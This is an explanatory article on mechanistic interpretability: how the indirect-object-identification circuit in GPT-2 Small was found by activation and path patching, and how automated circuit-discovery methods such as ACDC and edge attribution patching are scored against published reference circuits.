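# Measuring automated mechanistic interpretability with test sets of known circuits

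## How people find a circuit by hand

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its output. Engineers design the training procedure but not the computations the network learns, so researchers have to recover those afterwards. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) likened this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) hope it will bring a richer understanding of these systems and more reliable control over them.

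Much of the work concerns circuits, where a circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. People found the first circuits in language models by hand. Programs and AI agents now do parts of this job, and the natural way to test how well they do it is to compare their results with circuits that people already understand.

The standard example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It examines how GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and it nearly always does.

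### The parts of the network

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next. GPT-2 Small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through 12 layers. At each token position, every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream, and think of it as a communication channel because the layers pass information to each other through it and it does no processing itself. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into logits.

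Each layer has 12 attention heads, which work independently and in parallel, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). A head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then brings over a transformed version of what the heavily weighted positions contain. Researchers say the head "attends" to those positions. The weights depend on how well a query vector, computed at the receiving position, matches a key vector at each source position. A third vector, the value, affects what the head brings over. The MLP transforms the contents of each position separately and cannot move information between positions.

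Every component adds its output to the residual stream and every later component takes its input from there, so a head in layer 2 can directly influence a head in layer 9. Researchers can therefore treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components, such as heads and MLP layers, and whose edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. The size of the graph depends on how finely they divide the network. They can take whole heads as nodes, split each head into its query, key and value, use single neurons, or count the same head at each token position as a separate node. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph of GPT-2 Small with about 32,000 edges, 1,041 of which belong to the IOI circuit.

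### Activation patching

To learn which components matter, researchers interfere with them. Their main tool is activation patching, which means replacing a component's activity during a run with other values and measuring how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a general recipe. Applied to the IOI task, it goes like this:

1. Take the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and write a corrupted version that differs in one respect, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John".
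2. Run the network on the corrupted prompt and save the output of every component.
3. Run it on the clean prompt. When the computation reaches the component under test, say one attention head at the final "to", overwrite its output with the saved one and let everything after it compute as usual.
4. Take the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", and compare this logit difference with that of an undisturbed run.
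5. Do the same for every other component of interest.

Without patching, GPT-2 Small has an average logit difference of 3.56 on IOI sentences, and it ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. If patching a head greatly reduces the difference, the head was contributing something the task needs.

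What patching reveals depends on the corrupted prompt, because patching only detects components whose activity differs between the two runs. Suppose the corrupted prompt were "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The answer changes to "John", but it is still the first name in the sentence. A head that records only the answer's position would have the same output in both runs, so patching it would have no effect. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones detects the most components, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for finding and confirming all the relevant ones.

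The direction of patching also matters. The recipe above, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, puts corrupted values into a clean run and finds components that are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run and finds components that are sufficient to restore it. The two methods can give different results. If a head works only when two earlier heads both contribute, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising just one of them restores nothing. If either of two heads is enough, noising one has no effect because the other still produces the behaviour. The IOI circuit contains this second arrangement.

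Patching in a component's output from another prompt, called resampling ablation, is one of three common ways to ablate the component, or remove its information. Zero ablation sets the output to zeros, but nothing in training makes zero mean "no information", and later components may depend on the component's usual output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation and got noisy results. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts. Conmy and colleagues preferred resampling, citing an argument that zeros and averages both push the network into states it would never reach by itself, while a resampled value is at least one that the network really produces.

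As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, replacing an activation with an average or a resampled value deletes only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. This usefully leaves general grammatical processing alone, but it also means that the results depend on which prompts are chosen. An average over IOI sentences would lose the particular names but keep the fact that some name occurs twice, which helps to solve the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. The two methods also differ in how they measure effects. As *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out, mean ablation runs the network once on an average activation, while resampling ablation, done properly, runs it on many different activations and averages the effects.

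### The IOI circuit

A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, drop the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 of the network's 144 attention heads carry out something close to this procedure, and they sorted those heads into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
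|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it was |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went" by way of the previous token heads' record, and so also signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pick up that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
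| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but push their logits down |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Do little normally, and take over when someone ablates the name movers |

The negative name movers work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads lower the network's confidence, which would reduce the training loss when its answer is wrong. They are still part of how the network produces its output, so a search only for components that favor the right answer will miss them.

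The researchers found all this by working backwards from the output. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish a head that acts on the output directly from one that acts through another head, so they devised a narrower version called path patching. They gave one head its corrupted value, held every other attention head at its clean value, and recorded the input that the receiving component would then get. Then they ran the clean prompt again and changed only that input. Any effect on the output must have come through the connection between the head and the receiving component.

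Patching the connection from each head to the logits had a large effect for only a few heads in the last layers. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. On average, the three helpful heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) placed 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. The more a head attended to a name, the more its output favoured that name (a correlation above 0.81). The researchers also computed what each head would write if it attended entirely to a single name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The three heads were called "name movers" because they copy the names they attend to into the output.

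To find what directs the name movers to the right name, the researchers patched the connections into the name movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. With those four patched, the name movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary". These S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid, the position to avoid, or both. To separate the possibilities, the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from sentences where the name was different, the position was different, or both were. Inverting the position signal alone lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while inverting the name signal alone lowered it to 1.77. The logit difference is roughly 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal counts as 1 if intact and −1 if inverted. The mean error of this fit is about 7% of the normal logit difference. So the network relies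 mainly on the position of the repeated name, and less on the name itself.

Two more rounds of path patching led back from the S-inhibition heads to the duplicate token and induction heads, and from the induction heads to the previous token heads. The authors checked some of these roles outside the task by feeding the network 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. As expected, duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attended strongly to the earlier copy of the current token, and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attended strongly to the token after that copy.

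The last class of heads, the backup name movers, was unexpected. "Interpretability in the Wild" ablated all three name movers at once to check whether any had been missed. The logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. The paper includes eight of these backups in the circuit, using a cut-off on effect size that it calls arbitrary. It suggests dropout as a possible cause, since this training technique switches off random parts of the network and so rewards spare capacity. Backups make circuits harder to find, because ablating an important head can make it look unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backups usually make up only part of the loss, about 70% in one study, so the effect of ablating the original head tends to remain detectable.

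### Testing the circuit

A list of heads with plausible roles could still be wrong, so Wang and colleagues set three tests for it. All three use $F(C)$, the average logit difference after mean-ablating every head outside the circuit $C$. $F(M)$ is the same measure for the whole network.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full network's output. The gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ was 0.46, or 13% of the full network's score of 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the network's performance.

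A high faithfulness score does not show that a circuit is complete. If a network has two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough for the task, a researcher who finds only one gets a perfect score with half the explanation. The completeness test is meant to catch this by removing the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and the full network $M$ and checking whether the two still behave alike. The gap $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every $K$, but there are far too many sets to try them all. The researchers found small gaps when they chose sets at random or class by class. When they built sets one head at a time, picking heads that made a large difference, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. One such set consisted of heads 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, which come from three different classes.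 The researchers could not identify what the circuit was missing.

Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. A head passes the test if, after some set of other heads is removed, removing it too changes the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value. For instance, with the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, removing 7.9 lowers the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24. Every head passed, but some of the backup heads barely exceeded the threshold.

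"Interpretability in the Wild" includes a comparison that shows how little faithfulness can settle. The researchers tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers and three of the less clear-cut heads. Its performance differed from the full network's by 0.1, a smaller gap than that of the published 26-head circuit, so someone judging by faithfulness alone would have dropped half of the published circuit. The simpler circuit did worse on completeness when the researchers removed heads at random or by class, but the two circuits did about equally badly on the sets of heads chosen to expose gaps.

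The authors also tested their explanation on new sentences. If the network finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name too should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the network gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened 0.4% of the time. The authors admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, so the result is better evidence for duplicate detection in general than for the role of any particular head.

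The circuit includes only attention heads, with the MLP layers left running as normal. Ablating any single MLP layer other than the first did little harm, but ablating all the MLP layers after the first left the network unable to do the task.

### The workflow

Around the same time, another team did a similar study of how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. They traced this mostly to late MLP layers, which receive the year from earlier attention heads. Conmy and colleagues compared several such projects and found that they followed the same sequence of steps.

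1. Choose a behaviour, collect prompts that elicit it, and fix a metric for how strongly the network shows it. For IOI the metric is the logit difference. A sharply defined behaviour is easier to study than a vague one, which is likely to involve a mixture of circuits.
2. Choose the level of detail, which fixes the nodes and edges of the graph.
3. Patch repeatedly, removing components and connections that the behaviour does not need, until only the necessary ones remain. Researchers usually start at the output, find which incoming edges matter, and then treat the nodes at the other end of those edges in the same way.

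The parts that remain form the circuit, and the researcher then works out what each one does. In practice, researchers repeat the process several times, with slightly different prompts or a different level of detail, until the explanation satisfies them. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an AI system to do the patching step, adds that researchers settle the first two steps once for each behaviour, whereas the third requires searching tens of thousands of edges. That makes the third step the obvious one to automate, and Conmy and colleagues wrote a program called ACDC to do it.

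The workflow includes localisation, which is finding the nodes and edges that belong to the circuit, and explanation, which is saying what each part of the circuit does. A program could succeed at one without the other. For example, it could correctly report that head 9.9 belongs to the IOI circuit without saying that the head copies names. The two also need different tests, because a researcher can compare two lists of edges mechanically, but someone or something has to judge whether a prose explanation means the same as the expert's.

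In the manual study, localisation and explanation overlapped. Once Wang and colleagues knew that the name mover heads copy whatever they attend to, they had a reason to look next at the heads' queries rather than their values. This early explanation narrowed the search for the rest of the circuit. An automated method that does only localisation has no such guidance, so it has to try more edges.

### The labour involved

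Researchers in this area seldom report how many hours they spend finding a circuit by hand, but they agree that it takes many. Conmy and colleagues attribute the circuits found this way to "considerable effort and intuition" and call the dependence on manual inspection a major obstacle to studying larger networks. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) write in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that circuit analysis has typically taken substantial time and several researchers. Wang and colleagues studied only one narrow task in a small network, and they still left out some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time.

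Even with better tools, people still have to work out what a circuit does. In March 2025 Anthropic described a newer method that draws up a circuit for a single prompt, but a person needed a few hours to understand it, even for prompts of only tens of words. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, see the same imbalance across the field, with programs doing more and more of the localisation and people still doing most of the explanation. Their team and Haklay and colleagues each built interpretability agents to do the explaining. These agents are language models that choose and run their own experiments on another network and report what they find.

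### Known circuits as an answer key

An automated method is useful only if its answers are right, and wrong answers are hard to spot when nobody understands the network. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) complain in *MIB* that researchers often compare new methods with old ones through ad hoc evaluations whose results may not generalise. One remedy is to run the method on a behaviour whose circuit is already known and compare its answer with that reference circuit. For localisation, researchers can measure precision, the share of reported edges that belong to the circuit, and recall, the share of the circuit's edges that the method found. Mueller and colleagues point out that neither can be calculated without a known circuit. For explanation, researchers compare the roles the method proposes with the roles in the reference circuit.

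The value of scoring a method against a known circuit depends first on whether that circuit is correct. The IOI circuit is among the most thoroughly studied, yet "Interpretability in the Wild", the paper that introduced it, reports large gaps in it, found with a completeness test. Conmy and colleagues expect circuits found by hand to include some edges that do not belong and to lack others that matter more. When a method's result differs from such a circuit, the mistake may be in either one. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a network that contains a circuit they have chosen, but they then have to show that it resembles an ordinary network.

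A test set also needs enough circuits, since a method can do well on two or three by luck or through tuning. Few are available. Conmy and colleagues had five in 2023, two of them in tiny networks that a program had compiled from a known algorithm. Three years later, Haklay and colleagues assembled six analyses from the literature that explicitly described what the components do. These circuits are also not a fair sample of what networks do, because people pick behaviours they think they can explain.

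The circuits used for testing must also come from networks that resemble the ones people care about. Three of those six analyses are of GPT-2 Small, which has about 117 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the largest network studied in the six has seven billion. Mueller and colleagues warn that a network as small and weak as GPT-2 Small may use qualitatively different mechanisms from larger ones. If so, a method that scores well on the IOI circuit might not do as well on larger networks.

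Finally, the method must not have had access to the answers. This is a serious concern for interpretability agents, though not for programs that only patch and measure. The language model inside an agent was probably trained on many descriptions of the IOI circuit and can identify the name movers without running any experiments. Khan and colleagues left IOI out of their test for this reason.

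## Marking automated search against published circuits

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on five behaviours whose circuits people already knew. Faster programs have since appeared, but later tests followed much the same pattern. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses ACDC and three of the five circuits.

### How ACDC searches

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) takes over the patching step of the manual workflow. The user supplies prompts that elicit the behaviour, a corrupted version of each prompt, a graph of the network and a threshold, written $\tau$. The search then runs backwards from the output:

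1. Run the network on the corrupted prompts and store what every edge carries. Take the whole graph as the first draft of the circuit.
2. Start at the output node and pick one of the edges leading into it.
3. Remove that edge provisionally, by giving the receiving node the stored corrupted value in place of the normal one.
4. Measure how much further this moves the output from the full network's output. If the increase is less than $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
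5. Try every other edge into that node, then go to the next node back towards the input and do the same. The edges that survive are the circuit.

The distance in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the full network gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the draft circuit gives it $q_i$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and large when the circuit assigns low probability to tokens that have high probability under the full network. Suppose a draft circuit has a divergence of 0.20 and removing one more edge raises it to 0.23. The increase is 0.03, so ACDC removes the edge if $\tau = 0.05$ but keeps it if $\tau = 0.01$. Because the threshold applies to each edge separately, many small increases can add up to a large one.

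On the IOI task, with $\tau = 0.0575$ and whole heads as nodes, ACDC kept nine attention heads, all of which belong to the published circuit. The run took eight minutes on one GPU. On a finer graph, runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours.

ACDC decides whether to keep each edge once and does not revisit that decision. If either of two heads is enough for the behaviour, it removes the first one it tests, because the other still produces the behaviour, and then has to keep the second. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a toy network with this arrangement, where ACDC found only one of the two heads.

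"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compared ACDC with two older methods, both adapted to use corrupted activations. Subnetwork Probing (SP) gives every node an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. The node produces its normal output at 1, its corrupted output at 0, and a blend of the two in between. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to switch off as many nodes as possible while keeping the network's output close to normal, and SP then rounds each weight to 0 or 1. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) scores nodes without searching. It multiplies the difference between a node's normal and corrupted outputs by the gradient of the metric with respect to the node's output, and keeps the $k$ nodes with the largest scores.

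Both methods choose nodes, so the team counted every edge between two chosen nodes as part of the circuit. This puts both methods at a disadvantage in a test on edges. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that two nodes can both be important even when the edge between them is not.

### Scoring the edges

The test treats circuit-finding as a yes/no classification of the graph's edges, and uses the standard measures to compare the edges a method reports with those in the reference circuit. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of the reference circuit's edges that the method reports. The false positive rate is the share of the edges outside the reference circuit that it reports.

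Take an invented network with ten edges, four of them in the reference circuit. A method ranks the edges from most to least important, and the four true ones come 1st, 2nd, 4th and 7th. The two rates depend on how far down the ranking one goes:

| Edges kept | True edges among them | False edges among them | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
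| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. The four true edges and six false edges here form 24 such pairs. The true edges ranked 1st and 2nd are each above all six false edges, the one ranked 4th is above five, and the one ranked 7th is above three. The true edge therefore ranks higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

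ACDC and SP produce a single circuit per setting rather than a ranking, so the team ran them at many settings and joined the points. They drew the line between neighboring points pessimistically, as if the method picked up all the additional false edges before any of the additional true ones. A method that produces only a few distinct circuits can therefore get an AUC far below 0.5 without being worse than guessing.

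The AUC is also a poor measure of how many edges in a recovered circuit are wrong, because nearly all of a network's edges lie outside the reference circuit. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges, and one of the reference circuits has 262. A false positive rate of 1%, which looks excellent on the curve, means about 320 wrong edges, more than the reference circuit has.

### The 2023 results

Three of the five circuits are from language models. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits are both in GPT-2 Small. Greater-Than is the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. The Docstring circuit is in a much smaller network, with four layers of attention heads and no MLPs. This network predicts which argument a Python function's documentation should describe next. The other two circuits are in tiny transformers made with Tracr, a program that compiles a known algorithm into a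 network's weights. One computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x", and the other reverses a list.

In the main experiment, which used corrupted activations, the methods got these AUCs:

| Task | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
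| Tracr, reversing a list | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

ACDC did best on all three language tasks, even when the team scored nodes instead of edges, which is fairer to the other two methods. All three methods did badly on the Tracr networks, where the right answer should have been easiest to find. But ACDC recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly when the team patched in zeros instead of corrupted values.

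ACDC's lead on IOI and Greater-Than depended on using KL divergence as the metric. With each task's own metric, such as logit difference for IOI, ACDC's AUC fell from 0.869 to 0.589 on IOI and from 0.853 to 0.461 on Greater-Than. HISP then did best on IOI and SP on Greater-Than, while ACDC kept its lead on Docstring. Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence because it held up best across tasks, but they warn that the methods are very sensitive to such choices. A researcher studying a new behaviour has no reference circuit for checking which choice works.

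The result in the abstract comes from the Greater-Than task. ACDC kept 68 of the network's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which people had already found by hand. The resulting circuit included all five types of component in the published one. The precision is impressive, but the reference circuit has 262 edges, so the run recovered only about a quarter of it. The run also used the task's own metric, the setting in which the AUC was 0.461. A method can evidently produce a very good circuit at one threshold and still do poorly across the full range of thresholds.

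ACDC mostly missed the negative name movers, the heads in the IOI circuit that lower the logit of the correct answer. It did not find them at any threshold when its metric was logit difference. When the metric was KL divergence, which penalises any change in the output, whether it helps or hurts, ACDC found them only at a threshold of about 0.004. At that threshold it kept 443 edges, which involved several heads outside the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

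The team also checked whether the methods find circuits that do not exist. They shuffled the weights of a small network so it could no longer do its task, then had each method search the shuffled network for a subset that reproduced the original's behaviour. All the methods did much better on the intact network. But SP and HISP made some progress on the shuffled one, particularly when they replaced activations with zeros, which suggests they are somewhat more prone to reporting circuits that are not there.

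### Faster methods: EAP and EAP-IG

ACDC needs a separate run of the network for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of patching every edge from just two forward passes and one backward pass. Their method is edge attribution patching, or EAP. Suppose an edge carries $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the clean prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the corrupted one, and let $L$ be the metric. Then

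$$L(\text{edge patched}) - L(\text{clean}) \;\approx\; (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The gradient on the right is the rate at which the metric changes as the edge's value starts to move, and the bracket is how far the value would move. If an edge carried the single number 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient was −0.4, the estimated effect of patching it would be 3 × −0.4 = −1.2. One forward pass supplies the clean values and another supplies the corrupted ones. A single backward pass supplies all the gradients, because a node's input is the sum of the edges leading into it, so those edges share one gradient. EAP then sorts the edges by the absolute value of their estimated effect and keeps the top $k$, which can include edges that work against the right answer.

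EAP's formula is essentially HISP's, applied to edges instead of nodes. EAP had the highest AUC on two of the three tasks (IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than), and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the other.

This was surprising because the estimates are poor. On the Docstring network, where Syed and colleagues could patch every edge, the estimated effects explained only 27% of the variation in the real ones ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were on average about twice as large. In the worst cases, the effect levelled off as they moved an edge's value gradually from clean to corrupted, whereas the formula extrapolates in a straight line. They suggest using EAP to discard most of the edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which did better than EAP alone on Docstring.

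The straight-line assumption can also fail in the other direction. If the metric is flat around the clean value and changes sharply further on, the gradient is close to zero and EAP scores an important edge as irrelevant. With KL divergence this happens to every edge, because the divergence between the unpatched network and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, and the gradient at a minimum is zero. EAP therefore cannot use the metric that worked best for ACDC.

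Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this with a variant called EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. Instead of taking the gradient only at the clean prompt, they take it at several blends of the corrupted and clean prompts and average the results. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top} \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}.$$

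Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $z$ and $z'$ are the vectors for the two prompts as they enter the network, and the gradient is with respect to the input of $v$. With $m = 1$, the only blend is the clean prompt, so the method reduces to EAP. The team used $m = 5$, which makes it about five times slower than EAP but still much faster than patching each edge. Five steps may be more than it needs, since averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts did about as well on five of their six tasks.

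EAP-IG had better precision and recall than EAP when measured against the published Greater-Than circuit, for both nodes and edges. On IOI, the two methods were about equal on edges, in a comparison that left out all MLPs because the published circuit does not cover them. However, Hanna and colleagues put more weight on faithfulness, which they measured by patching in corrupted values outside each circuit. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full network, and 0 means it performs no better than the network does on the corrupted prompts.

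By this measure, EAP-IG was at least as faithful as EAP on all six tasks. On Greater-Than, EAP-IG's small circuits were more faithful by about 0.1. The gap was widest when the network had to choose a verb to agree with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet … are". EAP's circuits for this task had zero faithfulness until they reached 1,000 edges, because EAP missed the edge from the input to the first MLP. On IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by actually patching each edge passed 0.8.

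### Overlap with a published circuit is not faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues checked whether a circuit that resembles the published one also behaves like the network. For IOI, they took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the published circuit's nodes. Its faithfulness was 0%, compared with 51% for the equivalent Greater-Than circuit.

Counting nodes or edges treats them all as equally important, even though some matter more than others. The network cannot do most of these tasks without the edge from the input to the first MLP, yet missing that edge lowers an overlap score no more than missing a minor one. The 90% figure is also about nodes, and a circuit can contain nearly all the right nodes but connect them wrongly. An overlap score on edges would be stricter but would still weigh them equally. Hanna and colleagues suggest that researchers publish an importance score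 for each edge of a circuit, so that later comparisons can take importance into account.

They found the same problem when they compared circuits for different tasks. Across all task pairs, overlap predicted fairly well whether one task's circuit would work on the other ($R^2 = 0.74$ for nodes), mostly because of the easy cases, where two circuits shared almost everything or almost nothing. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a thing's category (diamonds are gems) had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it could not predict this difference.

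A method can therefore have a low AUC against a published circuit and still have found something useful, and a circuit with high overlap may not work. Replacing overlap with faithfulness also has a problem, because a circuit can leave out the negative heads and still score well on faithfulness.

### How reliable the reference circuits are

Conmy and colleagues doubted their own reference circuits because of how they compiled them. Researchers usually publish a circuit as a diagram of groups of heads with arrows between the groups. A test on edges needs a complete list of edges, so someone has to translate the diagram into that list.

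For IOI, the team connected every head in a group to every head in the next group, then added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs, which the published circuit leaves out. For Greater-Than, the published circuit includes every earlier connection into the queries of certain middle-layer heads. Listing them all would have more than doubled the size of the circuit, so the team included only those from early MLPs. For Docstring, the team used connections that the original researchers had thought likely to matter but had no software to test.

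Other researchers have translated the same circuits differently:

| Published circuit | Edges in Conmy and colleagues | Edges in Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | 963 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | 235 |
| Docstring | 37 | 24 |

These differences can change a method's score. A method that perfectly reproduced the smaller Docstring list would have a recall of at most 65% against the larger one, and for IOI the limit would be 92.5%. The number of heads also varies. The original IOI circuit has 26, while Haklay and colleagues list 18 in six groups, which is what remains without the eight backup name movers.

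Some of the reference circuits also reproduce the network's behavior poorly. In the full Docstring network, the logit for the right argument name is on average 0.48 higher than for the wrong ones. With everything outside the reference circuit ablated, the difference is −1.6, so the circuit on its own favors a wrong name. Geng and colleagues' own version of the Docstring circuit gave the same answer as the full network on only 34% of new prompts, compared with 99% for their IOI circuit. They then used several programs to find Docstring circuits of exactly the same size. On average, those from EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge-based version of SP matched the network slightly more often than the reference circuit did, by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points. Yet ACDC had its best AUC, 0.982, on Docstring. The AUC measures how well ACDC agreed with the people who had studied the network, so a high score here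 doesn't mean that it found a circuit that works.

The individual disagreements on Docstring are more informative than the score. In one run, ACDC included head 1.0, which was not in the circuit the original researchers had tested, but they later added it because it improved performance. The same run left out heads 0.2 and 0.4, which were in that circuit but turned out not to matter on these prompts. It also left out head 1.2, which the researchers considered helpful but not essential. ACDC found this head at a lower threshold.

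### The choice of ablation

Even without human error, researchers could disagree about which edges belong in a circuit, because the answer depends on how they ablate the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compares seven studies and finds that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in whether they ablated nodes, edges or whole paths, what values they patched in, whether they treated token positions separately, and whether they started from the clean or the corrupted prompt.

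The IOI circuit's faithfulness score varied widely when it was measured again with different combinations of these choices. The original figure of 87% came from mean-ablating nodes separately at each token position. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores. Resampling tended to give lower scores than averaging, and so did ablating at every token position. Some combinations put the circuit above 100%, meaning that it favoured the right name more strongly than the full network does, and others put it below 0%, meaning that it favoured the wrong name. The IOI researchers had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, and testing it in that form gave a median well above 100%.

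Smaller decisions also affected the score. It rose steadily with the number of prompts used to calculate the averages, and it was higher when the team calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged than when they averaged first. Under any one procedure, the score also varied widely between prompts, so an average of 87% partly reflects prompts where the circuit overshoots cancelling out prompts where it falls short.

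If the IOI researchers had ablated differently, they might have kept different edges. Nobody can say which circuit would have been correct for a normally trained network, but the algorithm in the Tracr networks is known, and the paper explains why ACDC appeared to fail on them. In the network that computes the proportion of "x", one edge carries information from the input to an attention head in the second layer. The head uses only the position of each token from this edge, and positions are the same in every prompt. Resampling, which replaces the edge's value with one from another prompt, therefore changes nothing, and a search that uses it will correctly drop the edge. Replacing the value with zeros destroys the position information and breaks the network, so a search that uses zeros will correctly keep the edge.

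Conmy and colleagues had included this edge in the reference circuit, which is correct when activations are replaced with zeros, but then marked searches that used resampling. This mismatch caused the low scores in 2023. When the later team removed the edges that resampling does not need from the reference circuits, and adapted SP and HISP to work on edges, all three methods recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly. Both versions of the circuit are valid, and the choice between them depends on whether working out a token's position counts as part of the task.

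### What a score can still show

A score against a published circuit is most useful for comparing methods, provided that they all use the same list of edges and that the list suits the way they ablate. An error in the list affects every method, although not always equally. ACDC's lead over HISP on Greater-Than, 0.853 to 0.693, is large enough to be meaningful for the settings the team used. Its lead over SP on IOI is 0.046 and reverses when the metric changes, so it is little evidence of which method is better in general. Comparing AUCs between papers is riskier still, since one paper may use the 1,041-edge version of a circuit and another the 963-edge version.

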